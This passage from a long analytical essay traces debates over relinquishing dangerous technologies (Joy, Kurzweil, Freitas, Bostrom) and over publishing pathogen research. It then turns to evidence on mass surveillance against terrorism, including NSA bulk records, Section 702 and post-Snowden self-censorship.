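One of Kaczynski's bombs badly injured a friend of Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and Joy felt that he might easily be the next target. He thought the world was lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, asked readers of *Wired* to consider what such a man could do with a plague. The essay reached far more people than Drexler or the Extropians had. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, credits it with introducing many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of these groups, the ETC Group, later demanded a moratorium on all nanotechnology research.

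Joy wrote that building nuclear bombs had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and that chemical and biological weapons had usually required large programmes. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to be different because their products could copy themselves, so an attacker would need to make only a few. Companies would develop these technologies for profit, and small groups could then misuse them without large plants or rare materials. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and feared it would give extreme individuals a power that only states had held.

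Joy's claim that "knowledge alone" would be enough was too strong. Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but it failed to kill anyone with anthrax or botulinum toxin in the early 1990s. Growing and spreading a pathogen takes practical skill that people do not get from reading papers. Joy also thought that the breakthrough to Drexler's assemblers would probably come within 20 years, but it has not. His view of the direction of change was better supported, since techniques that once needed a specialist laboratory do become cheaper and easier.

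### What relinquishment would have to check

Joy thought the only realistic course was relinquishment, by which he meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He rejected leaving the Earth because it would abandon most people and the danger might follow those who left. He also rejected Drexler's active shields because one could attack the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body.

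His main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in 1969. The United States had realized that such weapons were hard to invent but easy to copy, so its own research might arm its enemies. Most countries later joined treaties banning biological and chemical weapons.

Joy acknowledged that a ban on research needs some way to catch those who break it. The harder it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, he wrote, the harder a ban is to verify. He thought that military and civilian uses of atomic energy had been reasonably separable in 1945, though the consultants of 1946 had found considerable overlap. Such uses of the new technologies are hardly separable at all, so inspectors would have to check commercial laboratories on an unprecedented scale, and look in "cyberspace" as well as in buildings. He expected strong resistance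 to the loss of privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to swear something like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

Under relinquishment, researchers would lose some freedom to investigate and publish, and outsiders would gain the right to inspect them. Monitoring might stay targeted if the forbidden work needed special equipment. But Joy had argued that ideas, unlike uranium, can be copied freely and need no refining. If he was right, inspectors would have to look for the ideas on ordinary people's computers, and it is hard to see how the monitoring could stay targeted.

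His precedent is also less encouraging than he made it sound. The biological weapons treaty of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it only in 1992. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too, much as the consultants of 1946 would have predicted. In 2001, the year after the essay, the United States rejected a draft inspection system, partly because it might expose American companies' secrets. The American decision to give up biological weapons may still have been wise, because a country can gain by not inventing weapons that others would copy. But it was a government's decision about its own laboratories, so it offers little guidance on stopping a private person.

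### Kurzweil's narrower version

Joy first became alarmed in a hotel bar in 1998, when he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil predict that people would merge with robots. The two men agreed about the dangers to a surprising extent. Kurzweil (2000) wrote in *Promise and Peril* that he often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies Joy feared were impossible, but he objected to Joy's remedy.

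Kurzweil objected that people with cancer were waiting for treatments that depended on the same biotechnology, and that a country that gave up the field would be committing economic suicide. He also argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology as if it were a single project, because engineers in many industries were making things smaller for different reasons and would together arrive at it anyway. If governments banned the whole field, he thought, the work would go underground, and terrorists and other irresponsible people would have "a monopoly on deadly expertise".

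In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) Kurzweil added that only a worldwide totalitarian system could halt progress in all these fields, which was close to what Drexler had said in 1986. Together, the two objections imply that an ordinary ban would leak and that only a police state could prevent the leaks. This is a good argument against trying to stop a broad technology for ever, but a weaker one against trying to slow it down, because secret researchers have trouble hiring, buying equipment and learning from others' mistakes. A leaky ban that delayed a weapon by 20 years might be worth having if others used the time to prepare a defence. It would do more harm than good if it mainly held back the people working on the defence, as *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* predicts a ban on nanotechnology would.

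Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, which forbids a particular dangerous thing without restricting the rest of the field. One example, from the Foresight Institute's proposed guidelines, was that engineers should not build machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment. Another was to ban self-copying machines that carry their own instructions. In Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", each machine instead has to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, so one that escapes cannot reproduce. Such rules would hinder medicine very little, and inspectors would at least know what to look for. But whoever ran the server would have great power in a world that depended on such machines.

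The narrow version of giving up technologies works best for machines that do not exist. Kurzweil conceded that the broadcast architecture is impossible in biology, because a bacterium or virus carries its own instructions. There is also no obvious small part of biology to give up, since a method for studying how a virus infects people may be equally useful to a vaccine maker and an attacker.

Kurzweil did not think that narrow bans would be enough. His other proposed protections included "computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement organizations", and he mentioned that intelligence agencies already searched telephone calls automatically for particular words. So both men accepted more surveillance. Joy wanted inspectors, who would mainly deal with scientists and companies, to check that nobody was doing the forbidden research. Kurzweil would let most research go ahead and have the police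 look for people who misused it, with surveillance that could cover anyone with a telephone.

Kurzweil took some comfort from how computer viruses had been contained. People had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but defences had developed alongside them, and he put the damage at less than 0.1% of the benefits of computing. He admitted that computer viruses do not usually kill anyone, but argued that this strengthened his case because society would respond far more intensely to a lethal replicator. That response could still fail, since programmers had improved their defences by studying thousands of successful attacks and could restore a damaged computer from a copy.

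At a House Science Committee hearing in April 2003, Kurzweil testified that technology had made people immeasurably better off and that the remaining suffering created a moral duty to keep seeking knowledge (Kurzweil 2003, *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*). Congress in effect sided with him later that year, when it passed a law to fund nanotechnology research.

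### How a runaway replicator would give itself away

Joy and Kurzweil argued about replicators without calculating how fast one could spread. Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, supplied the calculations within weeks of Joy's essay. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) uses the word "ecophagy" for the conversion of the living world into machines. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, posted to the Extropians list, the programmer Hal Finney (2000) raised several concerns about the paper but thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often relied on generalities.

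The calculation starts with growth that nothing holds back. If a population begins with mass *M*₀ and each machine takes a time *τ* to build its own mass, the total after time *t* is

*M* = *M*₀ e^(*t*/*τ*)

Freitas estimated that the smallest workable machine would weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg and take about 100 seconds to copy itself. The world's living matter contains enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of such machines, which is about 7 × 10³² times the mass of one machine. The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 76, so the machines would need 76 times 100 seconds, or just over two hours, to reach that mass.

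Machines drifting from one place at the speed of the wind, about 10 metres a second, would take around a month to cover the globe. An attacker could avoid most of this delay by starting in many places at once. With a million evenly spaced starting points, the machines would need only about 40 minutes.

Heat is a much harder limit to evade. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machinery would release about 100 million joules, so converting all 5 × 10¹⁵ kg of living matter would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. The Earth can lose extra heat only by becoming warmer and radiating more. On his figures, a planet four degrees warmer radiates roughly 10¹⁶ watts more than it receives from the sun. At that rate, losing the heat would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months. Faster replicators would heat the planet more and be detectable sooner. In one of his examples, heat begins to limit the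 machines when they have consumed only 0.001% of living matter, and they need another seven months to finish.

He worked through several other cases, in which the machines grow somewhere else first.

| Where the replicators grow | What would reveal them | Time available, by Freitas's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| In plants and animals, with warming held to about 4°C | Heat | About 20 months |
| On the seabed | Warmer water near the bottom | Detectable before they use a billionth of the carbon there |
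| On bare rock and soil | Samples of the ground | About 2.6 years to equal the mass of all life on land |
| In the air, powered by sunlight | A dimmer sun | About 3.5 hours from 1% dimming to darkness |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's abstract that every case examined appears to allow early detection. Freitas noted that better dust monitors might find airborne machines much earlier, and that the machines' growth would slow sharply once they blocked the light. He also designed a clean-up in which a million sites, roughly one for each town, would each launch 88 kg of small robots carrying nets. The robots would sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day. But someone would have to build all of this equipment and store it at the sites in advance, to defend against a weapon that did not exist.

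The heat estimate depends on how much energy the machines waste. Freitas noted that in theory they might release only a thousandth as much energy, in which case the final doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water the machines would need. No known design came close to this, and he thought early machines would be wasteful, so 20 months is a reasonable figure for a first attempt but might not hold for later ones.

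Freitas considered a deliberate attack the hardest case, because the defenders would need to find the machines while they were still multiplying unnoticed. He calculated that looking inside every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year would take 10²¹ microscopic inspectors. Together they would fill only about 1,000 cubic metres and use about 0.1% of the power that people generated at the time. If such inspectors were possible, the space and power they needed would not prevent surveillance this intimate.

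His actual recommendations were much milder. He wanted an immediate international moratorium on building artificial life in non-biological hardware, with computer simulations exempt. He also wanted satellites to scan the Earth's whole surface in infrared for unexplained hot spots, and a long programme of research into defences. The moratorium is the sort of fine-grained relinquishment Kurzweil favoured, and the satellites would collect little information about people.

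This scheme is the most attractive in the debate for anyone who values privacy, but it works only if the weapon produces a signal that ordinary life does not. Replicators that ate forests would give off detectable heat. Growing a virus in a small laboratory would produce only about as much heat as a refrigerator, and the first sign of an attack might be patients in a hospital.

### A recording of everything

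In *What Price Freedom?* (2006), Freitas asked whether an omnipresent recording system that stopped terrorists would also stop justified resistance to tyranny. In July 1944 a group of German officers tried to kill Hitler with a bomb in a briefcase. They had planned in secret, collected explosives and lied to their colleagues, as terrorists do. A system that recorded every conversation and reported every plot would have stopped them as reliably as it stopped terrorists. The two cases differ in whether the government deserved to survive, and a tyrant would not programme the system to take that into account.

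One possible answer is to record everything but lock the recordings until a court opens them. This would help the police solve crimes and leave most people's secrets unread, but it would not stop a first attack. Stopping one would require a person or a machine to examine the recordings as they came in, and the same monitoring would also have found the conspirators of 1944. Legal safeguards can limit how the results are used, but a tyrant who inherits the system can change the law and read everything his opponents said before he came to power.

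Another answer is that people can resist without secrets. Huge crowds brought down East Germany's government in the autumn of 1989, even though the secret police knew who was demonstrating. The police failed to stop them because too many people took part and because commanders did not order their forces to shoot. This gives some hope, but the crowds grew out of small groups that had met for years, and a more ruthless government with better records could have arrested their members at the start. Drexler's warning also applies, since a ruler with weapons that operated themselves would not need obedient soldiers.

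The best reply seems to be to have the system detect only the means of mass killing. Rebels need to talk, print and organize in private, but they don't need a plague, and a just rebellion would not use one. Resistance would therefore still be possible. This reply works only if such a detector can exist, which is plausible for replicators but much more doubtful for pathogens.

In *Molecular Manufacturing and 21st Century Policing*, Thomas Cowper (2006) warned against simply denying powerful tools to the police. He expected a frightened public to demand protection after a catastrophe. If the police could not provide it, soldiers, security companies or vigilantes would. He pointed to private groups that already patrolled the border between the United States and Mexico with camera drones. Of all these possible protectors, he wrote, only the civil police have sworn to uphold everyone's liberties.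 That oath offers limited protection, since many police forces have broken it. But Cowper was right that keeping the police weak is not enough to keep a society free, because citizens who feel unsafe may turn to someone worse.

### The argument enters existential-risk writing

The usual definition of existential risk comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) and counts only extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of potential. Bostrom argued that ordinary ways of managing risk do not work for such dangers. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, calls the definition's threshold unnecessarily high because it leaves out global disasters that cause mass suffering but that humanity survives. The definition also matters for the argument about surveillance, because almost any measure that might prevent a total and permanent loss can look proportionate.

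Bostrom thought that a powerful country or coalition should be ready, as a last resort, to act first and alone, because states may fail to agree on controls in time. In his view, if a country pressed ahead with a technology that would very probably destroy humanity, others would be justified in attacking it even if it had not yet harmed anyone. He insisted that the attack should do no more than necessary.

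It is difficult to disagree with him in so extreme a case, but governments would have to know they were in one. In March 2003, a year after the paper appeared, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, largely because they believed it was hiding weapons of mass destruction. They were wrong, even though intelligence agencies had been watching Iraq for over a decade and United Nations inspectors were in the country until days before the war. A policy of striking first therefore requires far better knowledge of other countries' laboratories than governments have usually had, and it gives every suspected country a reason to hide its work.

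Bostrom's other main proposal, which he called differential technological development, was gentler. Governments would try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, much as in Drexler's selective delay. In biology, this would mean funding vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying work on weapons. Bostrom thought this might be possible even though he doubted that any ban on a profitable technology could be fully enforced in a world of many independent states and limited surveillance, at least if the technology needed no rare materials or large plants.

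This is better than both Joy's proposal and a police state, since a government can pay for vaccines without watching anyone. But someone has to predict whether a given piece of research will help attackers or defenders more, and the 2005 and 2011 influenza disputes showed that experts can disagree completely about that.

In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), Bostrom described a political order that could solve these problems. A singleton is a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or something stranger. It could end arms races and enforce a ban everywhere, and better surveillance would make it easier to establish and maintain. Bostrom acknowledged that if a singleton goes bad, nobody outside it can correct it. A singleton could protect humanity from one existential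 catastrophe and still be another by his own definition, since his 2002 paper had listed a repressive global regime among the existential risks.

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, brought the worry to a general audience in *Our Final Hour* (2003). He gave civilization no better than even odds of surviving the century, mostly because of what one irrational or careless person might do. He had bet $1,000 that bioterrorism or a biological accident would cause a million casualties by 2020. Covid-19 had killed more than a million people by the end of that year, but nobody has established whether it began with a laboratory accident. Rees recognized that controls strict enough to stop individuals would reduce people's privacy and freedom, and he doubted that controls on research could be enforced everywhere.

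Richard Posner, an American federal judge known for applying economics to law, was more willing to restrict civil liberties. In *Catastrophe* (2004), he argued that their proper extent changes with the danger. In his view, courts and legislatures should reduce them when a further restriction would increase safety more than it reduced freedom, and restore them when the danger recedes. He was willing, for example, to keep some foreign students out of courses that might help them make weapons.

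He multiplied the size of a loss by its probability. He valued the loss from human extinction at 600 trillion dollars, a deliberately low figure, so a chance of one in 10 million a year would cost 60 million dollars a year. This method is useful when physicists can put a limit on the chance of an accident. It is much less useful for terrorism, because nobody knows the probability to within a factor of a thousand, so the result is equally uncertain. A high enough guess at the probability would justify almost any restriction.

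Posner's calculation could still be fair if it included the risks of surveillance. A surveillance state might last for generations and might do permanent damage. Anyone who multiplies a small chance of a plague by an enormous loss should do the same with a small chance of permanent tyranny. Civil libertarians who treat the current level of privacy as sacred make the opposite mistake, as Posner said, because they assume that the danger surveillance is meant to prevent can never grow enough to matter.

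### The 1918 influenza genome

While these writers discussed hypothetical weapons, biologists had to decide whether to publish information about a real virus. In October 2005 *Nature* published the last parts of the genome of the influenza virus that had killed perhaps 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and *Science* published an account of how a team had rebuilt the live virus. The full sequence went into a public database.

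The American government had recently set up a panel of outside experts, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, to advise on such research. Officials asked it to review the papers shortly before they were due to appear, and its members voted unanimously for publication. They judged that the benefits of helping scientists recognize dangerous new strains and develop drugs and vaccines outweighed the risk of misuse. They asked for a note explaining the benefits and the safety precautions. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, wrote afterwards that he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it. The board could only advise, and the government had no ready way to stop the paper except by classifying it.

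Joy and Kurzweil had disagreed about relinquishment five years earlier, but now they wrote together in *The New York Times* that publishing the genome was "extremely foolish". *Recipe for Destruction* called the genome essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction, and argued that it was more dangerous than the design of an atomic bomb because a virus would be easier to make and release. Their proposal applied fine-grained relinquishment to information. Scientists could have published particular insights, such as which mutation helped to make the virus so deadly, and shared the complete sequence only with colleagues who gave assurances about security.

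The case against publishing the 1918 flu sequence was stronger than the board's vote suggests. Few researchers needed the whole sequence at once, and nobody can withdraw it now. But very few people in 2005 could have built a live virus from it, and the public was less vulnerable than in 1918 because related strains had circulated for decades and some existing drugs worked against the virus. Nobody is known to have misused the sequence in the 21 years since, which is mildly reassuring. However, the sequence remains public while building a virus keeps getting cheaper and easier, so publication may still lead to harm.

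### The bird flu papers

The next dispute began in 2011, when Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each submitted a paper on H5N1, a bird flu that seldom infects people but had killed more than half of those with confirmed cases. Both teams had produced versions that could pass through the air between ferrets, the animals scientists most often use to study human influenza. In December the advisory board recommended that the journals print the conclusions without the methods and details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012, leading influenza researchers agreed to pause such experiments.

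The board's plan depended on giving the missing details to people with a good reason to see them, but no system existed for doing so. Health officials in countries such as Indonesia, Vietnam and Egypt, where the virus was infecting poultry, could have used the details to look for dangerous changes. But someone would have had to choose the readers, check them and keep them from passing the papers on. Indonesia had already refused for a time to share virus samples, complaining that rich countries used them to make vaccines it could not afford. Letting those same countries decide who could read the results would probably not have encouraged Indonesia to share more.

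A meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured publishing in full after a delay, largely for these reasons. At the end of March the American board considered revised papers and changed its mind, supporting Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Most members now thought that the papers would not immediately help someone to cause harm and would help health officials watch for a pandemic. They had also learned that the virus in Fouchier's experiments was less lethal to ferrets than early reports had implied. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his paper abroad, and granted it in April. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

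The reversal partly reflected how late the authorities had acted, and it did not prove that publication was safe. The work was already finished, reviewers had read the papers, Fouchier had described his results at a conference, and newspapers around the world had reported that the experiments had worked. The experiments' funders could have asked much earlier whether the knowledge was worth creating, when saying no would have kept it from everyone.

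Bostrom had just named risks of this kind in *Information Hazards* (2011). The paper defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. A "data hazard" comes from details, such as a genome or a blueprint, and an "idea hazard" comes from the general idea, even without the details. An "attention hazard" arises when people point to something that was already available but that nobody dangerous had thought about. The board's proposed cuts would have removed only the data, and by then the idea had spread and the argument had drawn attention to it.

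Bostrom thought the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing rather than keep it secret, since ignorance has dangers too, and these are frequently greater. If a virus with pandemic potential is already evolving in poultry farms, hiding the warning signs hinders the people who might notice them. Secrecy also hides mistakes. The Soviet biological weapons programme was secret. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not establish the truth until the 1990s.

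Even warnings can do harm. In 2004 the journalist Alan Cullison described in *The Atlantic* a 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, then Osama bin Laden's deputy, that had been found on a computer in Kabul. Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Anyone who argues in public for watching laboratories or suppressing a paper has to explain the danger without being able to control who hears the explanation.

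## What mass surveillance against terrorism achieved, 2001 to 2026

After al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on September 11, 2001, the American government tried to find terrorists before they attacked. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk and reading some international messages without warrants. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, and officials had to defend these programmes in public. The resulting debate produced much better evidence about surveillance than Drexler, Brin or Joy had. Terrorists have been far less destructive than the attackers those writers feared, but finding them also means picking out a few dangerous people from a huge population.

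### The false-alarm problem

Suppose a country has 100 million people, 100 of whom are plotting attacks. A computer system searches everyone's records and flags 99% of the plotters and only 0.1% of the innocent people. That amounts to 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of the people flagged is a plotter.

To see why, let *b* be the share of the population who are plotters, *s* the share of plotters the system flags, and *f* the share of innocent people it flags. The chance that a flagged person is a plotter is

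*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

A flag multiplies the odds that someone is a plotter by *s*/*f*, which is 990 here. That is strong evidence, but the odds start at one to a million, so they rise only to about one to a thousand. For half the flags to be correct, even a system that caught every plotter could flag at most one innocent person in a million.

The trouble is that plotters are rare. An example on the blog Schneier on Security uses a hypothetical, much cruder test for sociopaths that is right 90% of the time. If 4% of people are sociopaths, just over a quarter of the people it flags are sociopaths.

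An agency can improve on one in a thousand in several ways.

| Change to the example | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Better indicators, which flag only 0.001% of innocent people | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| One follow-up check, which keeps 90% of flagged plotters and 1% of flagged innocents | 89 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Two such checks | 80 | 10 | 89% |
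| Screening only 100,000 people, who include half the plotters | about 50 | 100 | 33% |

Follow-up checks are the most practical of these, because investigators need to check only the people the computer has already flagged. If each first-stage flag took 40 hours to check, the whole list would occupy about 2,000 investigators for a year, a number a large country could employ. But the checks must not share sources of error, because two checks that rely on the same wrong record will repeat the same error.

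Each check also lets some plotters go. In 2011 the FBI interviewed Tamerlan Tsarnaev after a warning from Russia, found no link to terrorism and closed its inquiry. Two years later he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon. Narrowing the population also misses some plotters, since in the last row of the table nobody examines the other 50.

### Why plotters are hard to recognize

The 99% is the most doubtful number in the example. An agency can estimate its false-alarm rate by running the system on ordinary people, because nearly all of them are innocent. To estimate how many plotters the system catches, it needs to test the system on many known plotters, and there are few.

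In *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), a National Research Council committee examined data mining, the automated search of large databases for useful patterns. Banks were already using it against credit-card fraud. They see many frauds, so their systems soon learn which patterns matter, and they can usually clear up a false alarm by contacting the customer. Counter-terrorism analysts have few real cases to learn from, and their opponents try to look ordinary. The analysts also have to link records from different databases, which often attributes one person's details to someone else. The committee concluded that identifying terrorists automatically was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal".

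The National Research Council was much more favourable to searches that start with a suspect and trace his contacts, payments and journeys, and had little doubt that these help investigators. It also thought that computers could usefully look for patterns known from earlier attacks, partly because terrorists would then have to try unproven methods. It rejected searches for anything unusual, because most unusual behaviour is harmless and the false leads would exhaust investigators.

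Some defenders of data mining rejected such criticism. Kim Taipale (2007), who ran a research centre on technology and security, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that many critics fundamentally misunderstood how agencies could use it. The best argument for this view is that nobody has to act on a single flag, as the table above illustrates. The committee accepted that analysts could narrow down leads in stages, but insisted that no one should be arrested, searched or denied a right on the basis of a computer's result alone.

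The committee did not test a working system, so its conclusion rests on expert judgement. It looked for tests by others, but seven years after the attacks the National Research Council reported finding little evidence that anyone had effectively evaluated the government's existing programmes for detecting terrorists.

### Bulk telephone records

The NSA's collection of telephone records is the clearest test of mass surveillance, because it covered a large part of the American population without prior suspicion. The records listed the two phone numbers, date and time of each call, but not what anyone said. If analysts had a suspicious number in Somalia, for example, they could find out who in the United States had been in contact with it. The government relied for legal authority on Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed six weeks after the September 11 attacks.

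General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told Congress in 2013 that the agency's programmes had helped prevent more than 50 potential terrorist events. Bergen, Sterman and colleagues checked such claims in *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (2014), a report for the New America Foundation, a think tank. They listed 225 people recruited or inspired by al-Qaeda or a similar group, most of them charged in the United States since September 2001. They then tried to establish from court records and news reports how each investigation had begun.

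| How the investigation began | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tip from the family or local community | 40 | 17.8% |
| Informant | 36 | 16.0% |
| Report of suspicious activity from someone else | 19 | 8.4% |
| Intelligence from the CIA, FBI or another source outside the NSA | 18 | 8.0% |
| Routine police work | 12 | 5.3% |
| The suspect's own publicity | 9 | 4.0% |
| NSA surveillance of foreigners abroad under Section 702 | 10 | 4.4% |
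| Bulk telephone records | 4 | 1.8% |
| NSA surveillance under an unknown authority | 3 | 1.3% |
| Nobody prevented the attack | 12 | 5.3% |
| Unclear | 62 | 27.6% |

Of the 163 people for whom it is clear how the case began, the NSA started the cases of 17, or about 10%. Even if it had also started every unclear case, its share of all the cases would be 35%.

The four people in the row for telephone records all came from one case. Basaaly Moalin, a taxi driver in San Diego, had sent $8,500 to al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia, but had not planned an attack. Officials had said that bulk records saved precious time, but the FBI waited two months after the NSA's tip before tapping his telephone. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that the bulk collection had been illegal but upheld the convictions.

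Benjamin Wittes, the editor of the legal website Lawfare, called the count "fatally flawed" in *A Critique of the New America Foundation's Recent NSA Report* (2014). He objected that the NSA is a foreign intelligence agency whose best work might disrupt a plot abroad and never lead to an American trial. Prosecutors also tend to conceal its tips. He thought it a mistake to look only at how cases began, since telephone records could show after a bombing whether the bombers had accomplices overseas. Of the 105 separate incidents behind the 225 names, 24 were older than the 2006 legal basis for the telephone programme.

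These are serious objections to using the count against the NSA's foreign surveillance. They are much weaker as a defence of the telephone programme, because the government justified it as a way of finding plotters inside the United States, and those are the people on the list. Bergen and colleagues also doubted that officials would have hidden their best successes while fighting to keep the programme.

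The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reviewed the programme with access to classified files. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the telephone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. It also found no case in which they had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or stop an attack. The records had arguably identified an unknown suspect only in the Moalin case, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. The Board voted three to two to recommend ending the programme.

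Congress did so in 2015. Under the replacement, telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court's approval to obtain records linked to a particular suspect. The Board later found that this smaller programme had cost about 100 million dollars in four years and had only twice produced information that the FBI did not already have, which in one case led to an investigation.

Together, these findings are strong evidence that bulk telephone records did little to stop terrorism. Agencies often had enough data. Bergen and colleagues pointed out that American agencies knew before September 11 that two of the hijackers were in the country, but failed to share or understand the information they had.

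### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the calls, emails and other messages of selected foreigners who they reasonably believe are abroad, with the help of American communications companies. A special court approves the rules once a year, but not each target. Analysts do not need to suspect a target of a crime, but they do choose particular people, so this is not mass surveillance in the sense used here.

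In a second report in July 2014, the Board found the Section 702 programme much more useful. In about 30 of the cases it reviewed, the programme first revealed unknown terrorists or plots, and in about 20 more it supported an existing investigation. Most of the cases were entirely outside the United States, so the New America list would have missed them, as Wittes argued. The Board linked information from the programme to well over a hundred arrests. It relied on cases the government had put forward and could not establish what would have happened without the programme, but it had applied much the same method to telephone records and found almost nothing.

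One probable reason for the difference is that the analysts start from a narrower population. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives an estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025, whereas the telephone programme collected the records of most of a country. Supporters also cite the House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026), which reports that Section 702 contributes to 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing. This figure shows that officials use the information a great deal, but it doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented, and the briefing covers spies, weapons and foreign governments as well as terrorists.

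The programme also collects messages that Americans send to its targets, and the FBI can search the collection for those messages without a warrant. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* quotes a letter in which more than two dozen advocacy groups say officials have misused the programme to spy on protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Under tighter rules, the FBI's own count of its searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. That count may be incomplete. According to press reports described in Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, the surveillance court criticized agencies in 2026 for using filtering tools to pull up Americans' messages without logging a search. The ruling remained secret, so outsiders could not tell how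 much this had changed the totals.

Section 702 lapsed in 2026, but surveillance under it continued. In April the House of Representatives voted 235 to 191 to extend the law to 2029, but on June 5 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill. The law was automatically repealed a week later. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders the court has already issued stay in force until they expire. The court approved the latest ones on March 17, 2026, so the Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants a warrant requirement, calculates that collection can go on until March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target and have to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent.

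Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection (Banner and Backbone, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). But he wanted a quick renewal because companies might begin to refuse orders. Some senators hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which party leaders were still negotiating on December 3 (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*).

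The main dispute is over whether officials should need a warrant to search the collection for an American's messages. In 2025 a federal district court ruled that they generally do, and the case was on appeal when the Congressional Research Service described it in *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. Such a requirement would give no added protection to foreigners, who are the only intended targets.

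### Self-censorship after Snowden

Surveillance can also affect people whom no system ever flags, if they stop reading or discussing things that might look suspicious. The best-known study of this is *Chilling Effects*, by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016). He used a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security monitored on social media to choose 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. He then compared their monthly views before and after June 2013, over 32 months in all.

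Views had been rising and stood at about 3 million a month just before the disclosures. Within two months they fell to about 2.2 million, a drop of more than a quarter, and they had not fully recovered a year later. Other groups of articles that Penney used for comparison did not show the same pattern, so a general decline in Wikipedia's traffic is an unlikely explanation.

The timing of the drop fits self-censorship well. However, the Boston Marathon bombing, two months before the disclosures, probably led many people to read articles about terrorism, and some of the later drop could reflect their fading interest. Monthly totals also cannot show who stopped reading, where they lived or why. The drop is therefore good evidence that something changed, but how much of the change was due to fear is uncertain.

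Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller effect in Google searches. They had people rate search terms by how likely each was to get the user into trouble with the American government, then compared how the terms' popularity changed after June 2013 in several countries. Searches for the riskier terms fell by a few per cent relative to the rest. In a survey by PEN America, a writers' organization, 16% of about 500 American writers said they had avoided writing or speaking on some topic because of surveillance, though more worried writers may have been more likely to answer. But Sören Preibusch (2015), a researcher at Microsoft, found that people hardly changed their use of privacy tools after the disclosures, so any fear was apparently too weak or too brief to make most people protect themselves.

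These results suggest that publicity about surveillance discourages some lawful reading, though probably less than Penney's figure alone would imply. Even a small effect could hinder the police, because families and neighbours started more of the New America cases than any other source, and people who feel watched may be less willing to call the authorities about a relative.

### From terrorism to larger catastrophes

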